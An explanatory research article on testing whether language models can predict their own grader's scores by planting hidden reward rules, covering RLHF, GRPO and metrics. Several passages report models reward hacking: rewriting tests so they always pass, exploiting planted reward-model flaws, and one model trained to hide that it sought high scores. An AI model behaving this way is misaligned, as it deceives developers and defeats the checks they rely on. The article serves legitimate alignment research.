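# Testing whether a trained language model can predict its own grader's scores, using rewards known to the experimenter

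## What does it mean for a model to predict its own grader's scores?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment by probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Developers train it further to make it a useful assistant, and much of that training depends on a grader, which scores the model's outputs. A grader can be a few lines of code, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs, usually from human preferences. In grader prediction, someone asks the assistant to estimate how the grader from its training would score or rank a particular output.

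Suppose a company trains an assistant to give travel advice. Its grader awards up to ten points for the quality of an answer and, by accident, two more if the answer mentions a river. This bonus is a quirk, meaning that it rewards a feature that doesn't make the answer better. After enough training, the assistant mentions the Danube even when it gives advice about cafés in Vienna. The advice alone can't show whether the assistant can also report that mentioning a river earns two points.

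### How a score changes a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training recipe that later ones build on. Training started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and each update made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model trained in this last step the policy.

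According to the paper, the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group of people, in this case a labelling team of 40 contractors. A fondness for rivers among a few dozen labellers could enter a reward model this way.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the goal of the reinforcement learning step. In slightly simplified notation, the policy's training looks for the π that maximises

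E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the grader's score, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drift: D_KL measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the price of moving. With a high β the assistant stays close to its old habits even where the grader would pay for new ones.

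Several algorithms train models toward this goal. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, usually trains an extra network to estimate the expected score, and compares each answer's actual score with that estimate. It also limits how much the policy gains from any single large change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network. It samples several answers to one prompt and compares their scores. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

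Suppose the travel assistant writes four plans for a weekend in Vienna, all worth six points for quality, and one of them mentions the Danube. The scores are 6, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the three plain plans get an advantage of about −0.58 each and the Danube plan gets about +1.73. The update then makes the Danube plan more likely and the others less likely. The higher score can't be traced to the river from these four scores alone, and the update favours the whole plan, including its length, tone and choice of museums. Training singles out the river only over many prompts, because it is the one thing the higher-scoring answers consistently share.

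Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which the better one is already marked. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model, and needs no separate reward model or fresh samples. The river quirk would then be in the preference labels, because whoever or whatever marked the pairs chose answers with rivers slightly too often.

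In the standard form of these methods, the policy never reads its score. Training uses the score to set the direction and size of a change to the policy's weights, then discards the score. So even if training teaches the assistant to follow the rule, it is far from obvious that the assistant can report it.

### Scoring well, predicting, stating and seeking

Four claims about the river assistant are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the next: it scores well, it can predict scores, it will state what it can predict, and it mentions rivers in order to get the points.

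The assistant needs only a habit to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. It scored well, though its policy had little to do with the coin. The river assistant might likewise have a habit of writing about water and no representation of a grader. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models report about their own behaviour, gives a general reason to expect this, which is that nothing in ordinary training selects for accurate self-models.

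A model can also predict its grader's scores without having the habit that earns them. An assistant that had read the company's scoring manual could predict the two-point bonus for mentioning a river and still never mention one. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers first used machine-written documents to teach a model that reward models make certain errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of those errors.

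The same experiment separated what the model could predict from what it would say. By default, the model readily admitted that it was trying to get a high score. The researchers then trained it never to admit this. When an auditor asked the finished model why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague reply about depth of flavour. Every test of grader prediction is limited in this way, because the experimenter wants to know what the model can predict but observes only what it states. If the river assistant ranks answers just as its grader would, including the odd cases, it must have the information from somewhere. If it ranks them badly, it may lack the information, or it may have it and not state it.

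A separate question is whether the model is motivated by reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues use a broader notion, reward-seeking, for behaviour that changes with what a model believes its grader prefers. If the travel assistant were convinced that its grader now deducts points for mentioning rivers, a reward-seeking assistant would stop mentioning them, while one acting out of habit would continue. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any thought about reward. Even if Turner is right, a model could still predict its grader accurately, but it would not be acting on the prediction.

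### Why developers would want the prediction

Graders can have flaws that their builders do not notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each reward signal "has its quirks", and the update had added one built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such clicks can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual pre-launch tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days.

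A later case closely resembles the one with the rivers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage the playful style of "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them, which nobody had intended. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 was already in training before OpenAI found the cause.

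OpenAI found the cause by sorting training outputs according to whether they contained the creature words and comparing their scores. That works well once somebody suspects goblins. The hope behind grader prediction is that a model could tell developers what to suspect. If asked what its grader scores too highly, the travel assistant would name rivers before anyone at the company had thought to count them. The developers could then check by running the grader on pairs of answers that differ only in the river. A false lead would waste an afternoon, which is minor compared with a recall. This is the most modest use of the idea and probably the strongest case for it, because the model's answers only have to be useful as leads, not reliable enough to trust without checking.

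Even so, the goblins show how a model could get its grader's rule wrong by inferring it from its own habits. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words, apparently because the data included earlier models' outputs. Part of a habit can therefore come from imitating examples rather than from the grader's scores.

### Why a real grader makes a poor first test

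Developers who ask a production model about the grader that shaped it can't tell whether its answer is complete. If the grader is a reward model they still have, they can run it to check any single forecast, but they have no full list of its quirks. Suppose the travel assistant names three quirks and all three prove real. Those could be the grader's only quirks, or three out of three hundred. If the assistant names none, it may not know the grader's quirks, or the grader may have none. Developers can therefore catch false alarms but cannot count misses. Production training also mixes many reward signals with different weights, so there may be no single grader for the model to describe.

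The other difficulty is that a real grader's scores mostly follow generic quality, meaning what any competent reader would call a good answer. A model can forecast that part without having learned anything from its own training scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, found that a small model with no training on the task predicted another model's scores well above chance. *Strangers to Themselves* similarly reports that how often a model agrees with things tracks how often other models do, so a forecast of the raw rate can succeed without self-knowledge.

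The river case shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the quality points have a standard deviation of 2, and one answer in ten mentions a river, regardless of quality. A model that judged quality perfectly but didn't know how rivers affect the score would produce forecasts that correlate with the grader's scores at about 0.96. It would have missed the only thing the developers wanted to find out, yet a correlation that high would usually be taken to show excellent knowledge of the grader.

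Both difficulties disappear when the experimenter writes the scoring rule. An experimenter who planted the river bonus without telling the policy has an answer key, and can count misses as well as hits. The experimenter can also build test cases where the bonus and quality favor different answers. For example, one answer might earn eight points for quality and not mention a river, while another earns seven and mentions one. A model judging by general quality would rank the first answer higher, but the grader gives it eight points and the river answer nine. Højmark and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured motives. They write that a real model offers no ground truth, so they checked their method on models whose disposition they had set themselves. Anthropic says it planted an objective in its model for the same reason, so that the auditors' final answers could be marked right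 or wrong.

Planted rules range from keywords and matters of style to flaws built into a reward model. The simplest can be checked without a judge. For example, the AI company Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using arbitrary words such as "silver" when writing prose on request, and a text search can show whether a response contains the word. Arbitrary words are also useful because hardly anyone would guess them, whereas a model might guess that a grader would approve of mentioning rivers in travel writing, since good travel writing sometimes does.

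No published study appears to have both trained a model on a hidden rule and checked the model's own predictions against that rule. Prime Intellect planted a rule to learn what makes a model exploit it more or less. Anthropic's model learned about its grader's supposed flaws from documents, whereas the river assistant would learn only from its scores. Zhang and colleagues asked for predictions and checked them, but against a judge in which nobody had planted a rule.

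## How is a hidden reward built and trained into a model?

A hidden reward is a scoring rule that the experimenter knows but never states to the model being trained. Researchers have trained many models on such rules, nearly always for another purpose, such as studying how a model learns to exploit a flawed score. The same methods can be used to test grader prediction, but they can fail in the same way, since in several of these experiments the model never learned the rule.

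### A reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called it "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against one of the small models and tracked the policy's gold score, which rose at first and then fell.

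For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − β log d). Here d is the square root of D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which measures the policy's drift from its starting model, and α and β are constants that can depend on the small reward model's size and data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Past that point, further training against the small model lowers the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of either the permitted drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Collecting ten times as much preference data therefore increases the gain only a little.

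With a gold reward model as the grader, the experimenter can check any single prediction of the grader's score but, as with a real grader, has no full list of its quirks. Later experimenters still used a known reward but replaced the gold model with rules short enough to write down.

### Rules an experimenter can write

The simplest rule rewards a keyword. A program searches each answer and adds a point if it contains, say, the word "copper", or a point for each time the word occurs. A single fixed bonus is safer, because rewarding every occurrence encourages answers that consist mostly of "copper". Once the policy has produced the keyword by chance, it can easily produce it again. A lexicon extends the rule to a long list of words, each with its own weight, and the program adds up the weights of the words it finds. A sentiment lexicon is much easier to guess than an arbitrary word, since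 anyone would expect "wonderful" to score higher than "dreadful".

Style rules reward or penalize features such as headings, lists and tone. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used text-search patterns to detect three such features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. When a pattern matched, they added a constant to a real reward model's score or subtracted it. They also added random noise to represent the other features that affect a score. Tone is harder to detect with a search pattern, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model judge whether an answer contained blessings or praised itself. A judge makes mistakes, and the policy trains on the judge's decisions rather than the experimenter's wording of the rule,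 so later predictions should be checked against the judge's recorded scores. Style rules are also easy to guess, since most models could suggest that lists score well.

Random weights on several attributes make a reward harder to guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) scored options such as flats on five attributes, with weights drawn at random from −100 to +100. An option's score is the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ. Because the weights are random, the highest-scoring flat may have low ceilings and no daylight, and a common-sense guess gets the sign of each weight right only half the time. The model must learn five weights, though, rather than the one word in a keyword rule. In that experiment it learned them from examples of choices, without a grader.

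A model trained only on a rule-based reward can become incoherent. Anthropic had this problem when it trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. A classifier checked each answer for the flaws and gave it a total of 0 to 2 points, with more for the first exploited flaw than for the next. Anthropic didn't include a real reward model because those penalise answers that exploit such flaws. It stopped training after 100 steps because longer training made the answers increasingly incoherent.

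Most experimenters would therefore add the quirk to an ordinary reward:

R = Q + λK

where Q is the quality score, K is 1 if the answer has the quirk and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues built their training environment, CHERRL, this way. One judge supplied Q, another supplied K, and λ was 0.5. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters by GRPO on two sets of tasks, instruction-following and medical questions, with four quirks each: particular words, a format, blessings and self-praise. Because they logged Q and K separately, they could see when the policy started to collect the bonus. In six of the eight runs this happened, somewhere between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, blessings in instruction-following and the format in medical answers, it never did. The researchers suspect that the model hardly ever produced those features in the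 first place.

The model learned a quirk sooner when it was more strongly associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association early in each run using an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the quirk is more common in good answers than in poor ones. On the medical questions, the model learned blessings (1.02) at step 68, particular words (0.91) at step 91 and self-praise (0.57) only at step 460. The same pattern held on the other set of tasks. Six runs on one small model are thin evidence, but it is plausible that a feature that tends to come with good answers gets reinforced along with them. The quirks that are quickest to train in may therefore be the worst ones for testing grader prediction, because a model could also guess a quirk that goes with quality.

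Choosing λ also involves a trade-off. The most useful test items are disagreement pairs, two outputs that the hidden reward and generic quality rank in opposite orders. A worse answer with the quirk outranks a better one without it only if the gap in quality is smaller than λ, so a small λ leaves few such pairs. But a large λ can lead the policy to ignore quality. Even with λ at 0.5, the model that learned to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a model trained the same way without the quirk.

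An experimenter can also plant a quirk one step earlier, in the examples a reward model learns from. According to *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), a few examples with a spurious pattern can make a reward model overrate that pattern, which may then appear in a large share of the policy's outputs. This is closer to how real quirks arise, but the experimenter has to measure what the reward model learned before they have an answer key.

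In programming tasks, the hidden reward can be a flaw in the program that checks the code. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a test in another. A model earned the reward if the test passed, and it could make the test pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target number, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, showed which answers were genuine solutions.

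The research group EleutherAI has built a larger collection, djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a separate exploitable checker for each kind, plus one secure checker. Some of the exploitable checkers amount to a keyword reward, such as one that passes any code with a particular string in a comment. Other exploits are hard even for good coding models, such as secretly altering the inputs used to compute the expected answer. The gap between the exploitable and secure checkers' scores measures exploitation only roughly, because some of the exploitable checkers also passed buggy code that contained no exploit.

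Flaws in a checker are realistic, but a model may not need training to find them. In Countdown-Code, the prompt includes the test file, so a model that predicts its score correctly may have just read the code.

### Making the rule hard to guess and impossible to read

A random number generator should choose the rule, because people tend to pick rules that make some sense, and a model can guess those. If the generator selects one of 50 features and whether the grader rewards or penalizes it, a blind guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

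Some replicas of the experiment should use the same feature with the opposite sign, so that one policy gains points for headings and another loses them. A model that merely guesses what graders tend to reward will make the same forecast in both cases and be wrong in one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a reversed reward for mathematics, which gave points for wrong answers, and a reward that depended on a coin flip. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a reversed reward, unlike a coin flip, still carries information about which answers are correct. A model trained with coin-flip rewards could therefore serve as a control twin, meaning a model with the same starting point and similar training but without the hidden reward.

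The rule must also stay out of every text that the policy reads, or the policy could learn it from the text instead of from the scores. Such leaks are easy to cause. EleutherAI deliberately put hints in its problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so that a model could in principle work out the exploit. Anthropic produced example answers by telling a model to maximise its reward model score and letting it plan in a private scratchpad. It then removed the instruction and the planning, but accidentally left some of the scratchpad's tags in the data. Neither the hints nor the tags did much harm in experiments about exploiting or uncovering flaws, but in a test of grader prediction, either kind of leak could explain a correct answer. Searching all prompts and training data for the keyword and its obvious paraphrases takes little effort and would catch most such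 leaks.

Finally, the experimenter should hold some rules out of training, to see what the model predicts when its training scores gave no evidence about them. If it does as well on those rules as on the trained ones, its predictions came from something other than the scores. Anthropic held out five flaws and removed every example answer to which any of them could have applied. It also repeated the training with two other choices of held-out flaws, in case the first choice had been lucky. The test prompts should be kept separate from the training data too. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) split their source documents into three non-overlapping sets, one to train the reward model, one to train the policy and one for testing.

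### Why a policy may never find the rule

Suppose the grader gives one point for the word "copper" and nothing else, and 1% of the travel assistant's answers happen to contain it. If GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt, the chance that none contains the word is 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%, so only about 7.7% of groups include a rewarded answer. In the other groups, every answer scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy can learn nothing about the copper reward. *LEEPS* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing training prompts, calls these zero-variance groups.

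When only one answer in a group contains the word, the effect is strong. The scores are a single 1 and seven zeros, with an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The copper answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the others get about −0.38 each. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) mentions that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes, a known property of GRPO.

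With 32 prompts in each training step, two or three groups per step would include the word, which is probably enough for learning to start. If only one answer in 10,000 contained it, such a group would appear about once every 39 steps, or two or three times in Anthropic's whole reinforcement learning run. Larger groups help, but a group of 64 would still lack the word more than half the time and requires eight times as many answers.

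Adding a quality score to the reward weakens the training signal from the bonus. If λ is 0.5 and the quality scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1, the bonus raises the copper answer's advantage by about 0.43, while ordinary differences in quality move that advantage up or down by about 1. The policy therefore has to sample many copper answers before the effect of the bonus stands out from this noise.

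The signal disappears again once the policy has learned the rule. If all eight answers contain the word, all eight get the bonus, and the comparison within the group cancels it out. For a feature that appears in a share p of answers, the chance that a group contains both kinds is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

| Share of answers with the feature | Groups of eight with both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
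| 1% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

Most of the evidence about the rule therefore comes in the middle of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studied what happens without such evidence, using 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model dominated the updates. An experimenter who trains far past this point could be testing a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps without a useful contrast, so it makes sense to also test copies saved in the middle of training.

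A common remedy for zero-variance groups is to discard them and sample more prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the full answers must still be generated first. This filter would do little for a quirk reward added to a quality score, because the total scores in a group nearly always differ. It would therefore keep groups that contain no information about the quirk.

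Rare features also cause problems when the reward's sign is reversed. If the reward subtracts a point for the word "copper", which starts out in only 1% of answers, training soon removes the word and few answers ever receive the penalty. The change is also hard to detect, because a policy that still used the word in 1% of answers would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing 300 answers without it. Reversed signs work better for features such as lists, if the policy already uses them in about half its answers.

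Contrast is needed outside GRPO too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy showed a language model a set of answers with their scores and asked what made some score higher. The model named the planted feature most often when a good share of the answers had it and a good share did not. These estimates were rough because each condition had ten trials.

### Warm-up, and what it gives away

A supervised warm-up can make the feature more common before reinforcement learning begins. In the warm-up, the policy learns to imitate example answers, some of which contain the feature. If copper then appears in 20% of answers instead of 1%, the share of informative groups rises from 7.7% to 83.2%.

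The two coding experiments suggest that this step often decides whether a model learns the exploit. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tried learned to exploit the test. They then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After that, several learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating in over 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. EleutherAI had tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but they learned to exploit its checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. It switched to supervised training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on the other 13. This worked better for one family of models than for another. Without any prompting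 to cheat, a GPT-OSS model exploited about 25% of the new problems, while a Qwen 3 model exploited under 5%.

But every warm-up answer with the feature is also an example of the rule. Khalifa and colleagues found that the examples affected how a policy cheated as well as how often. The model that reached 96% rewrote the test file, as some of its examples had done. A model that had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number in the puzzle instead of the test file. If the first model correctly predicted that a rewritten test earns the reward, an experimenter couldn't tell whether it had learned this from its scores or from its examples.

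Giving the control twin the same warm-up would limit this problem, because any knowledge from the examples would then show up in both models. Decoy words would also help. If the warm-up answers contain "copper", "velvet", "lantern" and 47 other odd words at equal rates, they don't reveal which word the grader will reward.

### What a policy can learn from each kind of training

Training on supervised examples is one of four ways experimenters plant a rule, and the policy can learn something different from each.

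| Training material | What the policy can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | What answers usually look like | Which feature earns points, or whether anything does |
| Preference pairs | Which of two answers is better | How many points a feature is worth |
| Scalar rewards | Which of its own answers score higher, and how much a feature matters next to other differences | The value of features that it never produces |
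| Synthetic documents | The rule itself, in words | Anything about the rule that the documents leave out |

GRPO rescales scalar rewards within each group, which removes information about their absolute size. If the grader gives points only for copper, a bonus of one point and a bonus of a hundred points produce the same advantages. If the grader also scores quality, the policy can learn how large the bonus is relative to the usual spread in quality, but not how many points it is worth. It would therefore be unfair to expect the policy to name its score out of ten. Asking it which of two answers scores higher avoids this problem.

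Unlike the other methods, synthetic documents, such as the machine-written ones Anthropic used, state the rule openly. Anthropic's documents raised the probability that its model gave to correct answers in a quiz about them from 42% to 90%, but the model didn't exploit the flaws more often until later training. A model trained on such documents is useful for studying whether models act on what they have learned about a grader, but it can't show that a model learns about its grader from scores.

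### Checking that the rule took hold

A policy may still not learn a planted rule, even if the grader applies it faithfully. Chen and colleagues set up their feedback to favor answers with a distinctive style, such as a short string of emoji, whenever the source document contained a rare marker. They trained 100 policies, half with those documents and half without, and measured how much the marker raised each policy's tendency toward the style. If one policy is picked at random from each half, the marker has the larger effect on the one trained with those documents only about 76% of the time. They conclude that reinforcement learning passes a reward model's preferences to the policy in weakened form.

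The experimenter has to check the trained model's behaviour on new prompts before asking it about its grader. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, did this well with a model trained to approve or reject loans by a single hidden criterion. On 2,000 new applications, the model followed its nationality rule about 99.5% of the time. The check also showed that the model never fully learned a rule that approved only applicants with no more than a high school degree. A poor answer from that model about its grader's rule would have been little evidence about its self-knowledge.

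When a model learns the intended reward only partly, the experimenter needs to compare its forecasts with both the intended rule and the slightly different rule that the model follows. Plunkett and colleagues estimated from each model's new choices the weights it was actually using, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for one model and 0.87 for the other. A model that accurately describes its own habits will better match the rule it follows, but when the two rules are nearly the same, it will seem to know the grader even if it doesn't know the intended rule.

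## How are the model's predictions collected and scored?

Once a policy's behaviour shows that it has learned the hidden reward, the experimenter can ask the policy about the grader. The question can take at least five forms, some of which require much more knowledge than others.

| Format | Example question | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | What score out of ten would your grader give this answer? | The grader's scale as well as its preferences |
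| Choice between two | Which of these two answers would your grader score higher? | Which answer the grader prefers |
| Ranking | In what order would your grader put these five answers? | Which answer the grader prefers, for every pair in the list |
| Weights | How much does each of these features raise or lower your grader's score, from −100 to +100? | The direction and relative size of each effect |
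| Free description | What does your grader reward? | The rule itself, in words |

Free description would be the most useful format for developers looking for unknown quirks, but training can easily distort the model's answer. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version, which used GRPO, a program scored each recipe by the share of these five ingredients that it left out. When Agarwal then asked the model which ingredients it would choose for a dish, it left out all five for about 92% of dishes, up from 4% before training. But when Agarwal asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.07 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

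Training had probably suppressed the names of these ingredients in every context, so the model might have answered this way even if it knew its own rule. The program had penalised the words wherever they appeared, and a correct answer has to contain them. The model had also mostly stopped naming these ingredients when Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use.

Conversely, a model that earns points for writing "copper" may put the word into any answer, including its answer to a question about the grader, and this habit would then look like knowledge of the grader. Asking the model to choose between two answers avoids both problems because it replies with only a letter.

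Free descriptions can also be incomplete. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that researchers trained to make models report what they have learned. They attached it to a rebuilt version of Anthropic's model with the hidden objective and asked the model 100 general questions. It described 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours but never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

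Giving weights is easier for the model because the question already names the features. Plunkett and colleagues asked for a number from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes, told the model not to state its decision, and averaged the replies from ten separate conversations. In a test of grader prediction, the list should include decoys, which are features that don't affect the score, because a list containing only "mentions a river" would reveal the rule.

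### What the wording changes

The question "Which answer would your grader score higher?" refers to the specific grader used to train this policy. If the experimenter replaces "your grader" with "a reward model", the policy can answer using general information from its training data, such as that reward models often favour long answers. The question "Which is better?" elicits the policy's own judgement. Training may have shifted that judgement toward answers that mention rivers, so the policy could choose the river answer even if it has not learned that a grader was involved.

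It therefore helps to ask all three questions about the same pairs. If the policy always answers the "your grader" and "which is better" questions the same way, those answers give no evidence that it distinguishes its grader's preferences from its own.

"Your grader" can also be unclear to a model that has had several graders. "The program that scored your travel answers" is more precise, but each added detail could hint at the answer.

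Rewording a question can change the model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judging models equivalent versions of the same instructions, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in maths problems, where words such as "more" and "less" biased models' answers toward the word in the question. An experimenter can limit these effects by using several wordings and by asking which answer would score lower in half of the questions.

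### Why rankings are fairer than scores

Because GRPO rescales scores within each group, it gives the policy no information about the grader's scale. Suppose a second grader gives 3r + 10 wherever the first gives r. The group's mean becomes 3 × mean + 10 and its standard deviation triples, so the advantage is

(3r + 10 − (3 × mean + 10)) / (3 × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

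The four Vienna plans that scored 6, 6, 6 and 8 would now score 28, 28, 28 and 34. Their advantages would still be about −0.58 for each plain plan and +1.73 for the one with the Danube. Two otherwise identical policies trained by these two graders would receive the same updates, so their answers could not show which grader had trained each one, and they could correctly predict 8 and 34 for the Danube plan only by luck.

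Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SetGRPO* by rescaling the scores of real groups of answers, for example by tripling them and subtracting 2. The updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those from the original scores, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions.

The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A grader that gave five extra points to every answer to a prompt about Vienna would produce the same training signal as one that didn't, so the policy can't learn whether a good answer about Vienna outscores a good one about Oslo. Each comparison should therefore use answers to the same prompt.

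A reward model's scores have a similar gap. The model usually learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged.

In the general objective E[r] − β · D_KL, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, and tripling the scores has the same effect on it as cutting β to a third. DPO trains on preference pairs, which contain no scores.

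The GRPO argument applies to the total score, and rescaling only one part of that score does change training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that in large groups, the correlation between an independent part of the reward and the advantage equals that part's standard deviation divided by the total's. If one part has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. A policy could reasonably learn very little about the part that varies less.

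GRPO's normalisation also preserves the relative gaps between scores. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it removes only shifts and rescalings, so squaring every score, for example, would change the training signal. In principle, a policy could learn that one answer scores much higher than another, but a test that requires the model to predict only the order is safer.

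Another weakness of absolute scores is that a model can predict them partly from the prompt. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti et al., 2026) predicted the average score of a model's answers to a prompt without seeing the answers. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variation between prompts, depending on which model wrote the answers. A policy could therefore seem to know its grader because it can tell which prompts usually score well. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this advantage.

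The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them, but the points above don't depend on this. *MENLO* (2025), which tested judgements of writing in 47 languages, found that models did clearly better when they saw two responses side by side. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that single scores were as reliable as comparisons or more so, and *Likert or Not* (2025) found that single scores on an 11-point scale could be competitive with ranking a whole list.

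An experimenter could ask the model to score each answer separately and use only the ranking of the scores within each prompt. This avoids effects from the order in which answers are shown, but it can produce many ties. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs*, one model's scores bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.

### Turning predictions into a number

Suppose the grader ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the policy predicts A, C, B, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs, the policy reverses two (B and C, D and E) and orders the other eight correctly. Its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 80%.

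Kendall's τ (tau) uses the same counts. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

τ is 1 for a perfect prediction, −1 for a fully reversed one, and 0 on average for guessing. If there are no ties, accuracy = (1 + τ) / 2, so the two measures contain the same information. Accuracy is easier to read, but it can make a weak result sound better. For example, an accuracy of 55% is a τ of only 0.1.

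The other two common measures need scores. Say the grader gave the five answers 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the policy predicted 9, 7, 8, 5 and 6. The mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes, here (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line, and here it is also 0.8. The last column shows the effect of tripling all the policy's predictions and adding 10.

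| Measure | Original predictions | Tripled, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 24 |

Only the mean absolute error changes, and it changes because of something that a policy trained with GRPO can't know.

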